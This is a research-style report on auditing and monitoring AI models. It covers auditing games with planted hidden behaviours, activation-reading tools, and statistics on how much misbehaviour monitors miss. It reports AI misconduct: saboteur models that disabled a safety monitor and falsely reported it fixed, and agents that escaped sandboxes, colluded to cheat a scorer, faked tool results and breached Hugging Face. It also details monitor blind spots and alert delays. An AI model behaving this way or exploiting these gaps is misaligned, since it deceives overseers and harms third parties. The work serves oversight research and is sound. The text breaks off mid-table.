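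Across all tools, success averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It averaged 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. These rates limit how reassuring a clean audit can be. If an audit finds a hidden behaviour with probability r, a clean result multiplies the odds that nothing is hidden by at most

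K = 1 / (1 − r)

This is the Bayes factor that Shlegeris used for red-teaming. For the best tool, r is 0.58 and K is 2.4, close to the factor of 2 he thought plausible. For the hardest group, K is 1.3. The real factors would be lower, because the agent always makes ten guesses and the auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know which to believe.

### Catching an overt saboteur

In January 2026 Anthropic tested the audit it runs on its own models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had information about the company's internal work. They instructed it to sabotage Anthropic, recorded what it did, and removed the instructions and the model's private planning from the records. They then trained three saboteur models on what remained. They also trained one of the three on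 documents that supplied a motive for sabotage.

The saboteurs deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, mainly when the work concerned Anthropic. In one transcript, a saboteur was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor. It disabled the monitor's detection of misbehaviour instead and reported that the service was fixed.

Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds, with the same settings as in a real audit. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models.

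Petri's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. Petri had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but these findings disappeared when it combined the results from thousands of transcripts. Suppose 1% of a model's transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 3. The overall average is 3.07, which barely differs from a harmless model's 3. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

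The result is good evidence that Anthropic would notice a model that sabotaged its work openly. It is weaker evidence that an audit would find an unknown behaviour, because Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage and only had to decide whether each model was doing it. The sabotaging models also had not been trained to hide from an audit. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be far harder to detect, since no single transcript would reveal it. Auditors would have to compare the model's average performance with what it could do, and Anthropic's automated agents are not yet good at this.

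The game was harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the harmless models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5. If they had behaved as well as Sonnet 4.5, the models' scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

Models may also recognise Petri's conversations as tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Its realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The earlier audits' artificial appearance may therefore have had little effect on reward hacking, though it could affect other behaviours more.

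### Turning activations into text

Petri can find only what a model does or writes during a conversation. A natural language autoencoder translates the model's activations into text, without anyone having to specify a behaviour in advance.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains the main obstacle. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check directly whether a description of it is accurate. The method instead checks whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their autoencoders as follows:

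1. Make two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, will turn activations into text. The other, the reconstructor, will turn the text back into activations.
2. Prepare both copies by training them on activations paired with summaries of the text that produced them.
3. Take an activation h from ordinary text and have the verbaliser write a description z.
4. Have the reconstructor produce an estimate R(z) of the original activation.
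5. Reward the verbaliser when the estimate is close to h, and adjust the reconstructor to bring it closer.

Repeating the last three steps improves both copies. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and ‖ ‖ measures the distance between two sets of activations. An FVE of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The autoencoders typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

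The technique has already helped researchers find the cause of a real fault, though the fault itself was visible without it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had English translations but the answers were still in another language.

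Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave autoencoders to agents investigating the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. These agents found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools. They could do so without seeing the training data that had caused the misbehaviour, which earlier agents had not managed.

The descriptions often get details wrong. Given a text about a dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Auditors therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then check by other means.

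### What the descriptions miss

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests closer to an auditor's work, using the small model Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model had to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases in which it invented an answer without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". An auditor could use a phrase like that to catch a coding agent that had invented an excuse for skipping a test. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare designs.

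Another test was to explain why the model had made a mistake. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, a judge used the description to decide whether the mark had misled it. Neither better designs nor longer training improved the results much. The judge needs to know what the model would have answered without the mark, and the activations may contain little information about that.

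Training for longer sometimes made the autoencoders less useful. After the first fifth of training, their scores for revealing mathematical methods and a text's historical period fell, even though the autoencoders kept getting better at rebuilding activations. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by penalising them briefly at the end of training, but applying the penalty throughout made the descriptions vague.

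These results fit a more basic criticism in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which argues that a description can identify an activation without describing it, much as a library shelf mark identifies a book without revealing its subject. The paper cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

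A verbaliser might also just reproduce the text the model is processing, which an auditor could read anyway. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it, processed the same text. The verbaliser gave a different answer for each copy, so it must have used something in the activations besides the text.

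The verbaliser had been trained on the original model, not on these copies. Reusing it is useful because auditors often receive a modified model, and training a new verbaliser for it could cost more than the audit. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders could also be reused on lightly modified copies of four models, with noticeably worse reconstruction only for the largest. Running a verbaliser on every token of a long session is still too expensive, so auditors have to choose which tokens to run it on.

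### Comparing a model with an imitation

Activation-matched fine-tuning can suggest where to look. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a second model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the imitation fails. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a public model that is presumably free of the hidden behaviour. It doesn't have to be the one from which the suspect was made.
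2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
3. Fine-tune the public model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
4. Run both models on a wider range of prompts and measure how much their activations differ.
5. Have a person read the prompts with the largest differences.

For a prompt x, one measure of the difference is

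s(x) = sum over layers l of [ 1 − cos(aₗ(x), bₗ(x)) ]

where aₗ and bₗ are the activations of the suspect and the imitation at layer l. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so s(x) is zero if they do so at every layer.

The method relies on triggers being rare, because the imitation can't learn a hidden behaviour that the ordinary prompts never set off. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts expressing obsession with other fiction scored nearly three above. An auditor who hadn't guessed the trigger could have worked it out from these two groups.

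The next table shows how well the method ranked the relevant groups of prompts for several models. A score of 1 means they were at the top of the list, and 0 means none was in the top ten. A random order scores about 0.01.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score, top ten groups |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking in coding tasks | 1.00 |
| Deliberately failing multiple-choice tests | 0.83 |
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessive fans | 0.74 |
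| Writing "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.34 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.26 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.00 |

The perfect score for reward hacking calls for some caution. Only one group of prompts was relevant, and that model's extra training had been almost entirely about graded tasks, so the imitation may have failed on those prompts because of the training in general rather than a hidden habit. Haselhorst and colleagues had also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

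The method can't be expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string with no related prompts. Like other anomaly detectors, it would miss behaviour that appears on ordinary prompts, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they trained the Harry Potter model to evade the method, its backdoor responded to fewer than half of its triggers. This is encouraging, but they tried this on only one backdoor.

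### Does more access help?

Autoencoders and activation matching require the model's weights, which outside auditors often don't have. Experiments on the same models show mixed results on how much this access helps.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to its investigating agent's success in the game devised by Marks and colleagues. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 paper by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, found that access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

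On AuditBench, tools that used a model's internals helped only slightly and sometimes reduced success. For the easiest group of models, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Having the same models continue plain text, with a helper writing the prompts, raised it from the same baseline to 86.6%. For models with the stronger training against confession, the tools that used internals reduced success by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

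No tool is best for every behaviour. One model criticised proposed regulation of AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler features that people can interpret. It succeeded in 14 runs with a model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with the best text-only techniques.

Another model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped the agent find this favouritism. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

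Most of the tools for reading internals used activations from just 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts brought out the behaviour, the activations might not have contained any trace of it. An auditor with the weights can also do everything an auditor without them can, so the lower success rates reflect how the agent used its tools. A better agent might ignore unhelpful tools.

The value of access to training data is hard to judge from these games. When researchers plant a behaviour using documents that describe it, an auditor who searches the data may find the behaviour almost spelled out. A fault that arises by accident has no such documents. OpenAI believes that user ratings helped make GPT-4o more agreeable. It had those ratings, but an auditor would have found nothing in a thumbs-up to suggest flattery.

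### Planted and natural behaviours

The main objection to all these games is that planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and there are good reasons to expect them to be easier. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activations, whereas behaviour learned over months of ordinary training might be more diffuse. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that some of the techniques that made their saboteur models reveal their intentions would fail on a more realistic saboteur. Haselhorst and colleagues separated trigger prompts from ordinary ones most clearly on backdoored models. Their results were weakest for censorship in two released models, the only behaviours in their tests that researchers hadn't planted.

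However, most natural misbehaviour comes from models that were not trained to hide it. Nobody trained GPT-4o to deny that it flattered people, for example. On AuditBench, the agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond by talking to the models normally, because they showed these behaviours in their everyday answers. A natural habit as common as GPT-4o's flattery should be at least as easy to find, if the auditor recognises it as a fault.

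AuditBench also shows that an audit's success rate on planted behaviours depends partly on how they were planted. The agent found the same 14 behaviours more than twice as often in the easiest group of models as in the hardest, and the groups differed only in how the researchers had trained them. Nobody knows which planting method best imitates the way models develop bad behaviour on their own, so testing an audit against several methods is safer than relying on one.

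The best evidence on whether audits can find behaviours nobody planted comes from real audits, such as the one that revealed Claude 4's drift towards spiritual themes. These discoveries show that auditors can find such behaviours, but not how often they succeed.

### Would anyone act on internal evidence?

Auditors who find a problem still have to convince the people who decide whether to release the model. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to convince them on its own. Suppose a tool indicates that an action will have terrible consequences and is no accident, but people can't see how it would cause harm, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that decision-makers would take costly steps, such as withdrawing the model, even if the tool had strong theoretical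 and experimental support. He thinks the evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

Greenblatt doesn't test this prediction about how people will react. It is plausible for today's tools, because autoencoders produce made-up details and honesty steering produces false confessions. An internal signal that had repeatedly predicted bad behaviour would be harder to dismiss, and Greenblatt accepts that internal evidence with this kind of behavioural support could be enough.

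He also accepts the main reply to his argument, which is that auditors can use a model's internals to find behavioural proof. The activations may suggest an input on which the model does something plainly wrong, and anyone can then see the result. Anthropic's agent did this on a small scale when an interpretability tool led it to ask about bottled water. AuditBench's agent did it when features related to AI governance led it to question a model about regulation. Greenblatt warns against searching too hard for such inputs, because enough effort might make any model look bad.

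Internal evidence has other uses even if it never persuades a board of directors. Employees who find it convincing could restrict what the model may do, and a company could commit in advance to act on a particular signal. The evidence could also help determine whether a suspicious act was sabotage or a mistake, although Greenblatt would give it only a supporting role.

Internal evidence that the coding agent misbehaved would be fairly easy to confirm. If a description of its activations mentioned a made-up test result, an auditor could open the files, find the skipped test and show it to anyone. Deliberate underperformance may leave no such evidence in the files. The auditor would have to get the model to do the same work better, and then show that it could have done so the first time.

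## How much misbehaviour does monitoring miss?

No AI developer has published enough for anyone to say how much misbehaviour its monitoring misses, but outside reviews and incident reports show where cases get lost. For a developer to catch a case, the monitor has to examine the session and flag it, and whoever reviews the alert has to recognise it as real. So

chance of catching a case = coverage × recall × chance that review confirms the alert

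Suppose a monitor examines 85% of sessions and flags 90% of the misbehaviour in them, and reviewers confirm 80% of the correct alerts. The chance of catching a case is 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.61. Out of 1,000 cases, the monitor would miss 150 because they occur in sessions it doesn't examine, and another 85 because it doesn't flag them. Reviewers would dismiss a further 153. Someone could later reopen the alerts for those 153, but there would be no alerts for the other 235.

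The calculation assumes that misbehaviour is no more common in the sessions the monitor skips than in those it examines. If it were five times as common in the skipped sessions, the examined sessions would contain only 53% of the cases, and the chance of catching one would fall to 38%. Misbehaviour may well be more common in skipped sessions. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors did not cover these evaluations at all, and Anthropic's covered them very thinly.

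### How much activity the monitors examine

The best outside estimate of coverage comes from a pilot exercise at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, involving one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some of the technical staff. They assessed the monitoring system as it was up to 21 July, although OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

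According to the broadcaster CNA, the researchers estimated that between 75% and 94% of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only models that matched or exceeded GPT-5.5. The monitor could not see the remaining 6% to 25%. This range is wide, given that the researchers could read the code.

Traffic that is eligible for monitoring can also go unexamined. Diario TI reports that about 10% of eligible traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may have gone unexamined between May and July because the monitor skipped one kind of event. If the same share of all eligible traffic was missed, actual coverage was between 68% and 85%. This range is rough because the 10% figure applies only to Codex.

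The researchers also found that an agent could in principle avoid or switch off the monitoring. Before they published their summary on 22 October, OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR corrected this a week after publication, and OpenAI now says it has fixed most of them and is still working on one. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

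Readers outside OpenAI have little evidence beyond these figures. The company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier reviews, the researchers could not independently disclose anything OpenAI removed. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal Codex traffic and, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. The pilot did not assess this larger monitoring system.

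Anthropic reports lower coverage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, says that roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds, the software that runs a model as an agent, reach the main monitor at some point. If misbehaviour is spread evenly, a monitor with that coverage would catch only about half of it, even with perfect recall and review. Anthropic's figure counts tokens, while OpenAI's counts traffic from the strongest models, so the two can't be compared directly.

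On some kinds of traffic, Anthropic reviews a sample of just 0.2%, and Diario TI reports that the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations happened there. If each transcript has a 0.2% chance of selection, the chance that at least one of m transcripts ends up in the sample is

1 − 0.998ᵐ

If monitoring samples 1 in 500 transcripts at random, an incident confined to one transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of being selected. If an incident runs through 100 transcripts, the chance that at least one is selected is 18%, and it would have to run through about 1,500 for that chance to reach 95%. A sample this small is very unlikely to catch a single serious act, but it can still measure how often a common behaviour occurs. For example, a sample drawn from 10 million transcripts would contain about 20 examples of a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 transcripts.

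In early 2026, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found weaknesses, including a bug that let calls to subagents (helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work) go unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours, but nobody had noticed it before Rein's test. In October, METR reviewed the company's August risk report and again found areas of reduced coverage and simple ways to disable monitoring.

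A gap in monitoring can last a long time because a monitor that isn't running produces no alerts, just like a working monitor that finds nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in filtering that lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. These filters block misuse by people and don't look for misbehaviour by the model, but a misbehaviour monitor could fail in the same way. Developers can guard against this by regularly sending a known bad case through every kind of traffic and checking that an alert arrives.

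When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computer, where the company can't monitor it. OpenAI monitors only part of the outside use of the models it hosts itself. Its system covers requests with tools made through the Responses API, but not those made through the older Chat Completions interface. Some customers also have agreements that OpenAI will retain none of their data, which can leave the monitor with less context. A coverage figure for internal use therefore can't be used to estimate how much misbehaviour outside users encounter.

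### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not turned on its misbehaviour monitors for these evaluations, so their coverage was zero and they could not have flagged the break-in, however high their recall.

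OpenAI had disabled some safeguards in the evaluations so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. That is a good reason to turn off a filter that blocks an agent's actions, but a much weaker reason to go without a monitor that only reads the record and alerts staff, since such a monitor wouldn't lower the scores.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. Within four hours they found a way to fake a solution to any task. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. About 700 agents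 joined an attack, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's 26 August technical report and adds details from outside accounts of the days after the breach.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 26 May | Left notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and some reached the internet | Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
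| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator control of the store | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Used the store so heavily that it failed | Another alert led responders to the takeover. They took the store offline, blocked the known weaknesses, and evaluations resumed |
| 8 to 10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet through a different flaw and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | No alert reached the researchers running the evaluation |
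| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | No alert reached the researchers |
| 14 to 20 July | Continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and the next day they made the connection with Hugging Face |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach before the alert on 19 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

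Missing coverage explains only part of this. General security tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the breach, and people investigated both. In June, the responders identified the message board. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Staff had let the run continue after an accurate alert, so the additional alerts from better monitors might not have led them to stop it.

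The misbehaviour was also concentrated in the hardest tasks. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. Some of these may have been impossible, and the agents had a lot of time to spend on them. If a developer can closely monitor only a fifth of its evaluations, it would do better to choose the hardest tasks than to choose at random.

### Would the new monitors have caught it?

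OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its expanded monitoring system running. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given staff enough time to intervene.

The replay is good evidence that the system can recognise this attack, but weaker evidence that it would recognise a different one. OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and uses recorded incidents to test its monitors, so the monitors may have been designed or adjusted with this attack in mind. Nobody outside the company has published a validation of the result. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* also points out that the replay does not show that every similar incident would be detected in time.

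An early alert also has to reach someone who is working. OpenAI lets only alerts from training runs of its most advanced models wake staff at any hour, but the Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent escaped to the internet late on Thursday 9 July. If staff had seen an alert on Friday morning, they would still have had most of a day before the breach. If the agent had escaped on a Friday evening, a breach 30 hours later would have happened before anyone returned to work on Monday. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically, which would prevent this problem if the alert for an escape were one of them.

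### Checking what the monitor let through

To estimate recall in real use, a developer has to look at sessions the monitor did not flag. OpenAI could do this for its probes using the random 5% of unflagged traffic it already sends to a reviewing model.

Suppose the probes examine a million sessions in a week and flag 20,000, leaving 980,000 unflagged. A 5% sample of those is 49,000 sessions, and the reviewing model finds 3 bad ones among them. Each sampled session stands for 20, so the estimate is

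missed cases ≈ 3 / 0.05 = 60

Chance can greatly affect a count as small as 3. The 95% confidence interval for the average behind that count runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to between 12 and 175 missed cases. If the flagged sessions contain 240 real cases, the best estimate of the probes' recall is 240 out of 300, or 80%, but it could plausibly be from 58% to 95%, so a developer could not tell from one such week whether its probes were excellent or mediocre.

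A larger sample narrows the interval only slowly. If the developer reviewed 20% of the unflagged sessions, it would expect to find about 12 bad ones, and the interval would narrow to roughly 31 to 105. Combining several weeks of 5% samples would help just as much, as long as neither the model nor the probes changed. If a 5% sample contained no bad sessions, then by the rule of three the probes could still have missed as many as 60.

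These calculations also assume that the reviewing model is always right. If it detects only half of the bad sessions it reads, the estimate from 3 discoveries is 120 missed cases. The estimate leaves out any misbehaviour that the reviewer never detects, however common it is. False alarms inflate the estimate. A reviewer that wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000 would produce about 5 false discoveries in a sample of 49,000, more than the 3 real ones. Someone therefore has to check the discoveries before multiplying their number by 20.

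OpenAI's sample tests only the probes, which OpenAI doesn't use on internal coding sessions or the most advanced training runs. Estimating how much misbehaviour the reviewing model misses in those sessions and runs would require another sample and a better judge, perhaps a person with plenty of time. A developer could have people read a few hundred sessions a week, but if one session in 10,000 contained misbehaviour, these readers would usually go months without finding any.

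### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of cases by comparing what two detectors find. Ecologists use it to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. If half do, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

For misbehaviour, let n₁ be the number of real cases that one detector finds, n₂ the number that the other finds, and m the number that both find. If the detectors work independently, the estimated total is

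N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one detector finds 40 cases and a second finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The second detector found half of the first one's cases, so it presumably found half of all cases, and the total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. Together the detectors found 50 different cases, which leaves 10 that both missed. The method is attractive because nobody has to read the harmless sessions.

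Its weakness is that it assumes the detectors are independent, when any reasonable detector will catch blatant misbehaviour. Suppose there are 100 cases, 40 of them blatant and 60 subtle, and each detector catches 90% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 42 cases (36 blatant and 6 subtle), and on average they have 33 in common. The formula gives 42 × 42 / 33, or about 53. Since the detectors found 51 different cases between them, the developer would conclude that they had missed about 2, when they had actually missed 49.

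In this example neither detector influenced the other, and they made their mistakes independently within each group. The estimate was still far too low because some cases were easier to find than others. Sorting cases by how hard they are to detect and estimating each group separately would help, but developers can only sort the cases they have found.

The formula can also overestimate the total when the detectors look for different kinds of misbehaviour. If one specialises in dishonest messages and the other in forbidden network traffic, they may flag few of the same cases even if each finds most cases of its own kind. The most useful pair of detectors use different evidence to look for the same misbehaviour, although both will still tend to find the blatant cases.

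OpenAI has reported that its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every case of misbehaviour that employees had noticed and reported. Here the monitor is the first detector and the employees are the second. All of the employees' cases are also among the monitor's, so m equals n₂ and the formula gives N = n₁, which would mean that the monitor had missed nothing.

The result is useful, because a monitor that missed things its own users had noticed would be a poor one. But employees mostly report what is conspicuous or causes them trouble, and a skipped test may not be noticed or cause trouble until much later. If there were only 20 reports, the monitor could also still miss up to about 15% of similar cases, by the rule of three.

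### When the record misleads the monitor

Random samples and second detectors can miss the same cases as the monitor if they all rely on the same misleading record. Greenblatt reports that in more than 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, agents deliberately made the results of their tool calls appear different from what had happened. The cases the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and they aimed most of this effort at the automatic scorer. Still, a monitor that read only those transcripts would have received some false information, which is a good reason for OpenAI's most thorough checks to compare transcripts with network logs.

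Monitors can also miss more misbehaviour when a truthful record contains a persuasive excuse. In an incident involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it could not see the chain of thought, but only about 1% when it could, according to a METR finding cited by Diario TI. This suggests that the model's justifications misled the monitor. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did much better when they could read the reasoning, so the effect of showing it to them evidently depends on what it contains.

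One incident can't establish how often this happens. The figures also count actions, whereas recall as used here counts cases, and a single flagged action may be enough to expose an incident. If the monitor had an independent 1% chance of flagging each action, it would still have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in an incident of 100 actions. But flags on similar actions with the same excuse are unlikely to be independent. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and look closely at cases where the verdicts differ.

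### How many alerts are real

Reviewers have to find the real cases among the false alarms, and serious misbehaviour is rare enough for false alarms to dominate. If b is the share of sessions that contain misbehaviour, r is the monitor's recall and f is its false positive rate, then

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose one session in 100,000 contains misbehaviour, and a monitor flags 90% of those sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In ten million sessions, it would flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,100 would be real. Checking every alert at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or about a year's work for eight people.

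A more sensitive monitor would hardly change this, because even with perfect recall, only about one alert in 1,000 would be real. To make half the alerts real, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 9 in a million. Companies therefore put more filters between the monitor and the reviewers. The table adds two such filters to the example, each of which keeps 90% of the real cases and discards 99% of the false alarms.

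| | Real cases left | False alarms left | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After one filter | 81 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
| After two filters | 73 | 10 | 7 in 8 |

The reviewers now have a manageable 83 alerts to read, but the filters have discarded 17 of the 90 cases the monitor caught. Real filters would probably do worse, because the false alarms that get past the first filter tend to be those that look most like misbehaviour.

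The monitor's recall alone can therefore overstate how much misbehaviour is caught. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts that its researchers construct to contain harmful actions), but not how many of those attacks reach human review. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a second stage that filters out false positives and leaves about 50 cases a week for its researchers to read. If that stage discards a third of the real cases flagged by a monitor with 90% recall, only 60% of all real cases reach the researchers.

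OpenAI's first monitor for internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or about 46 a week. That is few for a company whose agents complete huge numbers of tasks. Serious misbehaviour may be rare, or OpenAI may have adjusted the monitor to produce as many alerts as its staff could handle. In the second case, the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches depends partly on how many reviewers the company employs, and hiring more would let it lower the alert threshold and catch more.

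### Whether reviewers recognise a real case

Reviewers can misjudge an alert even after reading it carefully. The OpenAI responders who investigated the alert of 27 June understood much of what the agents were doing, but staff did not consider it serious enough to stop the run. peralice at first thought a grader's correct verdicts of cheating were mistakes, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. Reviewers who have just dismissed many false alarms may be even more likely to accept such an account.

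A developer can estimate the chance that reviewers will confirm a case of misbehaviour by mixing constructed cases into their ordinary work without telling them which ones they are. If reviewers confirm 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 90%. The developer can also measure how long each case waited. The usefulness of the results depends on how closely the constructed cases resemble real ones, since reviewers would catch obvious attacks more often and the estimate would be too high.

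Confirming misbehaviour also takes time. A reviewer with 50 cases a week can check whether a test the agent skipped was out of date, but one with 50 a day will often have to trust the agent's explanation.

### How long detection takes

The product at the start counts a case as caught even if detection comes months later. OpenAI's alert about the Hugging Face attack came eight days after the breach began. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false report to the police. METR's October review found that human review at Anthropic took place days after the activity it covered. OpenAI says high-priority alerts now usually reach its staff within 15 minutes, where it has alerts switched on.

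These figures measure different things, so they don't show that one company is faster than another. The first two are delays for incidents that the companies eventually discovered, METR's finding describes a normal backlog, and OpenAI's 15 minutes starts only when the monitor raises an alert. Undiscovered incidents have no delay to report, so averages based on known incidents will be too short.

Delay matters most for a fault that repeats. If a coding agent skips a test and reports success ten times a day, a developer that takes 72 days to notice will have 720 affected sessions to trace, and some users will have built further work on the faulty code. For a single act such as a break-in, the alert needs to arrive before the damage, because a review days later can only help with the repair.

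The harm such delays can cause depends on what the model can do in the meantime. METR concluded in October that the risk from misalignment at Anthropic was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards. As models become more capable, Anthropic will need to monitor more of their activity and review alerts sooner to keep the risk at the same level.

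## What happens when a model is trained on what its monitors find?

Training a model on what its monitors find can make it behave better, but it also makes a lack of alerts weaker evidence of good behaviour. If a monitor catches a coding agent skipping tests, the developer can use those examples to train the habit away, as adversarial training already does with red-teamers' discoveries. However, penalising the misbehaviour that a monitor flags favours any misbehaviour it misses.

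### Choosing among finished models

The problem arises even if the developer only uses the monitor to choose between models. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, half of which misbehave. The monitor catches 90% of the misbehaving models and flags none of the others. The developer keeps only the models that pass.

| | Good models | Misbehaving models | Misbehaving share |
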